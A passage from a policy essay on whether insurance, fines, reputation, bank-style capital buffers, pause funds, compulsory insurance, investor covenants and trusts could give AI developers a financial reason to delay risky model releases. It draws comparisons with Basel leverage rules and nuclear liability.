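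Many insurers are instead trying to avoid AI risks. Ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI by default because they did not mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions, the broadest of which excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while the others exclude only some of these. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the exclusion had reached thousands of policies by September.

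Insurers worry that a single error can cause many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty AI camera on a production line that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Insurers can usually absorb unrelated accidents because only a few happen in any month, but accidents with the same cause can happen all at once. Insurers also have few past losses from which to calculate a premium.

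Insurers' retreat from AI risks is far from complete. In September, the research organisation RAND found that most insurers had neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A lawyer interviewed by Jergler expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

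An exclusion is a poor substitute for a price because it applies equally to a careful developer's model and a careless one's. It might still hurt developers as a group. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, fears that businesses without cover will be slower to adopt AI. Those that do adopt it may ask the developer to bear the risk. *AI Governance through Markets* notes that some AI providers already offer unlimited indemnities (promises to pay for a customer's losses) to keep up sales. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. Such contracts can make a developer pay for part of the harm its model causes.

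Specialist AI policies are becoming more common. The reinsurer Munich Re, for instance, sells cover that pays when an AI product performs worse than its supplier guaranteed. But Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, finds that much of the risk still spans older types of cover. The insurer AXA XL has named four losses that businesses should prepare for: payment fraud using faked voices or video, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and a breakdown at an AI provider. AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for each, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*. All four are commercial losses that an insurer could imagine paying, and none is comparable to the losses from a pandemic that a model helped someone start.

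Developers have found it hard to buy enough cover. In October 2025 Insurance Journal relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another source said the figure was much lower, but the sources agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

Paying claims from investors' money gives shareholders a direct interest in preventing those claims. But money set aside for lawsuits cannot also cover a delay, so it reduces how long the developer can afford to pause.

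*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. Companies have legal reasons to describe their risks in the bleakest terms before selling shares. But if the warning is right, no insurer can quote a believable premium for a catastrophe, because none could pay the claim.

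### Lawsuits and fines

Courts have already made developers pay large sums, mainly over copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount. The settlement exceeded the company's revenue for the first half of 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 it earned that much in about eight days. Investors in a fast-growing developer may hardly care about a penalty that would have alarmed them a year earlier.

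Copyright claims are unusually well suited to the courts. The authors could prove that they owned the books, and lawyers could count the copies. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot caused a death. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that OpenAI faces a lawsuit from the family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The family has to show that the product contributed to the death, although many other things may also have contributed.

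Liability could also discourage honesty. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warned investors others might use its public statements about AI risks against it in court. A developer that publishes a worrying test result may give a future opponent evidence that would not exist if it had never run the test.

Regulators can impose fines without waiting for a victim to sue. The EU's AI Act sets one limit for providers of general-purpose models and a higher one for banned uses of AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a far lower limit for a first violation. Allmendinger and colleagues also mention European rules for online services, which may not apply to the release of a model. For a company with a yearly turnover of $65 billion, the limits would be:

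| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum at a turnover of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.95 billion |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | 6% of turnover | $3.9 billion |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $4.55 billion |
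| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of qualifying turnover or £18 million, whichever is higher | Up to $6.5 billion |

Anthropic's revenue had passed a yearly rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Suppose a developer of that size has a new model that would raise its revenue by 10%, or $6.5 billion a year, and that it would keep 40% of the increase as profit after paying to run the model. Skipping six months of safety tests would gain it $3.25 billion in revenue and $1.3 billion in profit.

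The EU's maximum fine of $1.95 billion is larger than that profit, so a developer certain to receive it would do the tests. But the developer would skip them if it thought the chance of that fine was below two-thirds (1.3 ÷ 1.95). A 20% chance of a fine at half the maximum would cost it $195 million on average, or 15% of the profit from skipping the tests. New York's $1 million penalty would cancel out less than three and a half hours of the extra profit.

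The EU fine deters a fast-growing developer even less, because its limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Randall puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its actual revenue for that year was almost certainly lower. A fine in 2026 could therefore have reached at most about $270 million, even though the business was already seven times larger by then. But the European Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, and losing those customers could easily cost more than the fine.

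Both laws punish breaches of legal duties, but a voluntary promise to delay a model may not create one. If a developer quietly drops such a promise and nothing goes wrong, a regulator may have no violation to punish.

### How reputation punishes failures

One reply is that fines and lawsuits are only a small part of what a failure costs a developer. Customers leave, talented staff resign and regulators become suspicious. A good reputation helps a developer win business, so its owners have a reason to protect that reputation even if no court orders them to pay.

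After an accident in October 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues describe both cases and attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. They also cite research in which AI providers reduced their systems' errors after an independent audit made those errors public. Public embarrassment can evidently lead companies to fix failures when someone measures the failure and names the company.

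However, keeping a promise can also damage a developer's reputation. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute over its refusal to lift its limits on military use could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Some customers and staff may have admired the refusal. But a developer that cares about its reputation will attend to the opinions that affect its revenue, and what buyers think of it does not necessarily match its safety record.

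*AI Governance through Markets* makes a broader case that insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks can reward safer AI. It values an investment as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. An investment with an average return of 100, a spread of 30 and a λ of 0.5 is worth 100 − (0.5 × 30), or 85. Suppose it also causes average harm of 50 to strangers. Its value to the investor is still 85, because E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. If a court made the company pay for all of that harm, the value would fall to 35. The paper accepts that markets alone cannot protect society, which follows from leaving harm to others out of E(X).

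How much of a harm returns to the developer depends on whether the victims can recognise it, trace it and make the developer pay. Roughly, the main cases compare as follows:

| Harm | Who could make the developer pay | Share likely to return to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice from a business's chatbot | The business, by leaving or claiming an indemnity | Large |
| Copying of protected work | The owners, in court | Large |
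| Leak of private data | Users and regulators | Moderate |
| Fraud by someone using AI | Victims who can trace the fraud to a model | Small |
| Disinformation | Nobody in particular | Close to none |
| A disaster that kills a million people | Survivors, up to what the developer owns | Small |
| Human extinction | Nobody | Only the developer's own lost profits |

The reply is therefore fairly convincing for the first few rows. A developer that leaks its customers' data will probably lose business, and financial pressure could weaken its safety precautions much as it does at airlines and factories. But victims of fraud and disinformation usually have no dealings with the developer. Harm to them costs the developer little, so it would not show up in the developer's accounts however much it grew.

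Victims of a large disaster, by contrast, would certainly notice and sue, but the developer could not pay them in full. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more when they assess regulations. At $10 million each, a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, more than six times what Anthropic was worth when it listed. Shareholders would lose everything after the first $1.5 trillion of harm, so they would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that.

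### Why nobody can price extinction

Nobody could collect payment for human extinction. Insurance pays survivors, a court needs a claimant, and a trader who correctly bet that a model would kill everyone would not be alive to receive the winnings. This would be true even if the developer had unlimited money and perfect insurance.

Share prices can't penalize an AI developer for risking human extinction, even if investors understand the danger perfectly. Investors normally respond to a dangerous company by selling its shares and buying something safer. But extinction would make every investment worthless, so switching to government bonds would not protect them. Widespread fear of extinction might push up interest rates, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save. That would make borrowing more expensive for everyone, including companies that have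 nothing to do with AI.

The only part of the loss that counts is the developer's own future. Suppose a developer will be worth 100 if humanity survives, and the chance of survival is 90%. Its average value is then 90. Rushing a release would raise the first figure to 105 but cut the chance of survival to 89%. The average value would then be 0.89 × 105, or about 93.5, so the shareholders would gain. Any increase above about 1.1% would be enough to make the extra percentage point of risk profitable for them. Many of them would presumably object as human beings, but the calculation includes only their money, not their lives or anyone else's.

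Regulators would have to impose any penalty for extinction beforehand, because no one would be left to pay or collect it afterwards. They could fine a developer for skipping a test or failing to contain a model, much as lenders use covenants to act before a borrower defaults.

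## Bank capital rules and proposed buffers for AI developers

Bank regulators already impose costs before anything goes wrong by making every bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Most large economies base their rules on standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators. One of those standards is a simple leverage limit, which is the closest thing in existing law to the ratio proposed for AI developers.

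### The Basel leverage ratio

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Leverage ratio* sets out the formula:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure

A bank must always keep its leverage ratio, which is its Tier 1 capital divided by its total exposure, at 3% or more. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, which can absorb losses while the bank stays open. Total exposure covers everything the bank owns or has lent, plus derivatives and promises that do not appear on its balance sheet, such as unused credit lines.

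A higher Basel leverage ratio is safer, unlike a higher debt-to-equity ratio. The bank in the earlier example, with loans of 100 and debts of 92, has a Basel leverage ratio of 8%. If it loses 3 on its loans, its debt-to-equity ratio rises and its Basel ratio falls to about 5.2%. At the 3% minimum, a bank owes about 32 times its equity.

The leverage ratio ignores how risky the assets are, while a bank's main capital rules multiply each asset by a risk weight. Suppose a bank has 30 in business loans with a weight of 100% and 70 in government bonds with a weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are 30, and the Basel minimum of 6% requires capital of 1.8. The leverage limit requires 3% of the full 100, or 3. The bank must meet both rules, so it needs capital of 3.

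### How banks gamed the risk weights

US regulators have switched between uniform leverage limits and risk-weighted requirements before. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) recounts that regulators set a uniform leverage limit in 1981. By 1987, Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker was complaining that the limit encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe assets. Regulators then introduced risk weights, and from 2004 the Basel standards let the largest banks estimate risk with their own models.

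Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks looked strong by the risk-weighted measure despite borrowing heavily. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) reports that the largest European banks typically had leverage of around 33 times their common equity, and that some reached 50. At 50 times, a 2% fall in the value of a bank's assets wipes out its common equity. The Basel Committee responded by adding the leverage ratio as a "backstop" to the risk weights.

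Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found good evidence that banks used their models to reduce their capital requirements. German banks moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages from 2007. For a while, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, though the estimate affected required capital at only one of them. The estimates that affected required capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the requirement by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

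The banks seem to have known that the loans they reported as safer were riskier than reported, since they charged higher interest on them. Banks that were short of capital underreported risk more. If regulators had used actual default rates, the required capital for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Behn and colleagues found that the bias was greatest in loans made after the rules changed. They did not find that banks simply lowered the estimates for existing loans. Banks' models apparently became less accurate once low estimates could save the banks money, which can happen without anyone deciding to lie.

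### Whether the simple limit made banks safer

A leverage limit creates a different incentive, to hold riskier assets. The bank with 30 in loans and 70 in bonds already holds capital of 3, so it can exchange 20 of its bonds for riskier loans without needing more. With 50 in loans, the risk-weighted rule also requires 3, and the bank would need more capital to take any further risk. The two rules therefore work better together than either does alone.

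Banks did take more risk, but only modestly. Acosta Smith and colleagues studied EU banks from 2005 to 2014 and estimated that those below the minimum leverage ratio raised risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets more than they otherwise would have. The extra capital more than offset the added risk. In simulations with minimums of 3%, 4% and 5%, banks became less likely to get into distress, even when the researchers tripled the extra risk-taking.

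Choi and colleagues found less encouraging results for the United States. At the end of 2013, the new leverage requirement was due to cover 15 banks. All 15 comfortably met the risk-weighted rule, but six fell short of the leverage requirement. Compared with 18 slightly smaller banks, the 15 moved into riskier securities, and the average yield on their securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points. The banks under most pressure also raised more capital. Overall, the 15 did not become clearly riskier or safer.

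In Britain, Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena found that banks subject to the leverage limit did not take more risk with their assets and slightly reduced their leverage. The price of insuring these banks' debt against default also fell relative to the price for other banks. A crude limit seems to have done some good and little harm, provided that a risk-based rule also applied.

### How US regulators loosened the limit

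The largest US banks used to face a stricter minimum leverage ratio of 5%, and their deposit-taking subsidiaries needed 6%. In November 2025 regulators lowered the banks' requirement to 3% plus an amount that depends on each bank's importance to the financial system, and capped the subsidiaries' requirement at 4%. The change took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025).

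The regulators' reasons are relevant to any simple limit. In *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC accept that leverage limits help when risk is hard to measure, but argue that a limit set too high pushes banks from safe assets into risky ones. Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*) estimated that the change would lower required capital by $13 billion at the parent companies and $219 billion at their subsidiaries, though the parents would still have to keep almost all of the $219 billion within the group. Opponents said the change would make the financial system less safe, and the staff acknowledged that banks could use it to borrow more against risks that the other rules miss.

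Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in October 2026 that banks had used the extra room from the eSLR reform to buy more US government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Regulators had wanted this, but it is little evidence of how the banks would cope with a crisis.

Regulators loosened other rules at about the same time. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) estimated that the final and proposed changes would together reduce required capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. Regulators have since adopted a cut in the simple ratio for small banks from 9% to 8% (Federal Reserve, *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) also finalised changes to its stress tests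 in September. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve expects to finish the rules for larger banks in December.

A buffer costs money every year, while the crisis it guards against may be decades away, so there is constant pressure to shrink it. Banks' leverage limits at least lasted long enough for regulators to loosen them through public rulemaking, with published estimates and objections. After 13 months, Anthropic dropped its promise to manage its finances to support a pause, and it did not list the change.

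### Capability thresholds as risk weights

AI developers' safety policies resemble risk-weighted capital rules for banks. A bank must hold more capital against a riskier loan, and a developer promises stronger precautions for a more capable model. In both cases, the company does much of the measuring itself.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses it if Anthropic determines that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The July version added that the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration and had found the threshold hard to define. That may well be right, but the company was also defining a test that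 it later told investors it might soon meet.

Researchers could catch the German banks because loans default often enough to compare thousands of forecasts with what happened a year later. Nobody can check a forecast about catastrophe this way, so a developer's estimates could become much less accurate before anyone noticed. A closer equivalent to the German study would be to have two teams test the same model, with only one team working for a company that wants to release it. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when significant parts of a report on a model above the research threshold are removed before publication. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

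A simple financial requirement, such as holding enough cash for a 12-month pause, would be harder to manipulate. But it would treat a company that makes a harmless image generator the same as one whose model could help design a virus. It might also have side effects like those in banking. If a cap on computing contracts forced a developer to cut back, the developer might keep the chips that serve customers and give up those it uses for safety research.

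### Money set aside for a pause

The most direct buffer is money that a developer can spend only on the costs of a delay. A board could start by estimating how much it would need, using a test that Sharma proposes. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay: which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and what would happen to cash, profit forecasts and staff pay. Sharma presents the 90 days as a stress test, not a universal standard.

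Under the assumptions used earlier for the affordable pause, a 90-day delay would have cost Anthropic about $5 billion in late 2026 if revenue stayed level. From October 2027, when its bills rise, the same delay would cost about $17 billion unless revenue had grown. OpenAI, which was losing about $3.6 billion a month, would need about $11 billion to cover a 90-day delay.

A separate fund would be more reliable than a stress test alone, which doesn't set any money aside and lets the finance chief choose convenient assumptions, as the banks did. Owners of US nuclear reactors must save for the cost of dismantling them, usually in a trust reserved for that purpose. A developer could pay into a similar trust whenever it signed a large computing contract.

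Holding a buffer costs a developer whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. If investors expect 12% a year and safe bonds pay 5%, keeping $17 billion in bonds costs about $1.2 billion a year. A company with tens of billions in revenue can afford that, but a smaller developer might have to give up a large part of its research.

A badly designed fund could be unusable. The economist Charles Goodhart compared some bank buffers to a taxi that must always wait at the station and so can never take a passenger. A rule that a developer must hold 12 months of cash "at all times" would have the same flaw, because the developer would break it in the first month of a pause by spending some of that cash.

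The rules for the largest US banks avoid this problem by adding a buffer above the 3% minimum. A bank that uses part of the buffer can stay in business, but faces increasingly strict limits on dividends and bonuses until the buffer is rebuilt. An AI developer could likewise spend its fund during a pause, on condition that it paid no executive bonuses and signed no new long-term computing contracts until it had replaced the money.

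Even a well-designed fund makes a pause possible without requiring one. Executives who do not want to pause can leave the money unspent, and those facing a weak quarter might call an ordinary product delay a safety pause to spend it.

### Compulsory insurance and proof of funds

A pause fund pays for prevention, whereas insurance pays people who have been harmed. Nuclear power is the main precedent for requiring insurance. In most countries with nuclear plants, the operator must pay for an accident even if it was not at fault, and must prove in advance that it has insurance or other funds to do so. Victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier made the mistake. A similar law for AI would have to decide whether the developer, the cloud company or the business that used the model must pay.

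In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government promise to pay for larger losses. Amendments in 1975 began to replace that promise with a pool funded by all reactor owners. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Owners therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a joint organisation to inspect the plants.

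If six AI developers shared a $16 billion pool equally, each would owe about $2.7 billion after a disaster at any one of them, which might lead them to demand evidence of each other's testing. But US agencies would value a million deaths at $10 trillion, and the pool would cover only 0.16% of that.

Japan's required nuclear insurance proved too small after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Operators had unlimited liability but had to carry only ¥120 billion of cover for a large plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the government had to rescue the operator, which could not pay everything it owed.

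Compulsory insurance also requires willing insurers, and many currently exclude AI. The law could let developers show other proof of funds, such as a bank guarantee or cash in a trust. Accepting a company's own promise to pay would be risky. Some US states let large coal companies promise to restore mined land without putting up a bond, and three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A high requirement, on the other hand, would keep out smaller companies that ought to take part, a problem Shavell identified.

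### Safety terms in investors' contracts

Investors could write buffers into their contracts without waiting for a law. A covenant might stop a developer from signing new non-cancellable contracts whenever it could not afford a 12-month pause. A simpler term would extend revenue deadlines by the length of any safety delay. If Google's funding targets worked that way, a six-month pause would move each target back six months without putting the money at risk.

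A penalty for breaking a safety commitment has to be large enough to matter to the developer. Some banks already offer loans whose interest rate depends on a social or environmental target, but the rate often changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On the $42 billion of notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom, a twentieth of a point would be $21 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about three hours. The contract already raises the interest rate from 9% to 13% during a "Breach Period", which would cost about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Nothing published suggests that breaking a safety commitment would trigger this increase, but the clause shows that a developer will accept a penalty of that size when a supplier insists.

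The harder problem is that investors would be enforcing a promise that mostly protects other people, so they could waive the covenant whenever a quick release looked profitable. A lender that receives more interest after a breach gains from the breach, as long as the developer can still pay. Sending the extra interest to an independent fund would remove that incentive, but the developer and the lender could still agree to change the contract.

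Customers may be better placed to insist on some terms. Sharma recommends that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when a developer weakens its protections, a right to have the problem fixed and, where possible, a way out of the contract. If a large customer could leave, it would be expensive for a developer to weaken its protections quietly. But most customers would use the right to leave to protect themselves, not the public.

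### Trusts and the approval of risky releases

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust protects the company's mission through control rather than money. Its trustees choose most of the directors and have no financial stake, so they can in principle support an expensive delay. The drawback for investors is that they cannot easily replace a board that puts safety first, but they still valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

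Under the trust agreement, as Sharma describes it, outside shareholders can sue to enforce its terms only if they hold at least 10% of certain votes, have held them for a year without a break, and keep them until the case ends. The calculation excludes the trustees' shares and the founders' special share. Ten per cent of all Anthropic's shares would have cost $150 billion at the listing price. The required stake would cost less because many shares have no votes, but almost no one could afford it. Anyone who first bought shares in the November 2026 listing could not meet the one-year requirement before November 2027.

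The voting trustees, Anthropic, and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% threshold. If they all chose to ignore it, neither an ordinary shareholder nor a member of the public could do anything about the trust.

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also lets investors with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the company's public purpose. The threshold is low, but the duty is weak because the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve.

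The trust also has little say over most individual releases. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust, which must both give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

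This exception covers the decisions in which competition is most likely to distort judgement, but not a decision to go ahead because executives have convinced themselves that the danger is small. Sharma also asks who ensures that the company gets the approvals, and how the board, the trust and management would settle a disagreement. The trustees could replace directors who ignored them, but that is a drastic and slow way to stop one release.

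Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could accommodate a financial buffer quite easily. It already requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with the policy and oversee whether safety work has enough resources. Anthropic could also require the officer to confirm, before the company signs a computing contract, that it could still afford a pause of a stated length. However, the board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing its approval, so this requirement would be safer in the company's charter.

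### Who would play the lender

Each of these buffers needs someone to demand it and to act when it shrinks:

| Who might demand a buffer | What they could do | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Vote against directors or sell shares | A delay costs them money, and most harm falls on others |
| Suppliers and their lenders | Refuse credit or ask for more cash | They want their rent, whatever the model does |
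| Insurers | Charge more or require tests | The worst losses exceed anything they could pay |
| Business customers | Leave, or ask for notice of changes | They cannot easily judge the testing |
| Trustees | Replace most of the board | Almost nobody can make them act |
| A regulator | Set a minimum for every developer | It needs a law, expert staff and independence |

Banks' own lenders do not do this job very well either. Most depositors never read their bank's accounts, because the government insures their deposits. As Behn and colleagues explain, such guarantees prevent panics but also encourage banks to take more risk and borrow more than is good for society. Regulators impose capital requirements partly to correct this, in effect acting as a demanding lender on depositors' behalf.

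The people an unsafe AI model could harm have even less protection than depositors, and a regulator could represent them as bank regulators represent depositors. Anthropic says in its policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must prove their systems safe and whether those developers' arguments were good enough.

An AI regulator would still lack the financial incentive that bank supervisors have to enforce a buffer. The US agency that insures deposits pays when a bank fails, so it has its own money to protect. An AI regulator that let a developer run down its buffer would lose only its reputation.

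### Why one developer's buffer is not enough

A buffer removes only some of the reasons for breaking a promise. In the earlier decision rule, suppose V + B is $4 billion, the investor weight is 0.45, and a delay would cost $8 billion in sales lost to rivals and $2 billion to raise emergency money. Investors' losses count for $4.5 billion, which is more than V + B, so the developer breaks its promise. With a pause fund, it avoids the emergency fundraising, investors' losses count for only $3.6 billion, and it keeps the promise. But if a rival then releases a stronger model and the lost sales rise to $12 billion, investors' losses count for $5.4 billion, and the developer breaks its promise even though the fund is still full.

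Banks face a similar problem, which is one reason international standards exist. If only one country required larger buffers, its banks would be at a disadvantage. If every AI developer had to hold a buffer, paying for it would not put any of them at a disadvantage, although a pause by a single developer would still help its rivals.

Competition law limits developers' freedom to agree on a common buffer or a common pause. US law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products can look much like a cartel. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The subscribers will probably have to prove an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully reach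 the same view independently.

Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI developers could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss when to release models could also use those discussions to keep prices high.

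The legal risk probably depends on what the developers agree to. A shared method for calculating how long a pause a developer can afford would not restrict anyone's products. A shared minimum would raise every developer's costs and might keep out new ones. An agreement to stop releasing models for six months would help safety most but would be the hardest to defend in court.

A law that required the buffer would avoid most of this risk, because a company that obeys a legal requirement is not conspiring with its rivals. But such a law could take a long time to come into force. The Basel Committee recommended its leverage ratio in 2010, and US banks did not have to comply until 2018. Choi and colleagues found that banks began to adjust in 2014, almost as soon as regulators had settled the details. A buffer rule could therefore influence the contracts developers sign now, even if it were years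 from taking effect.
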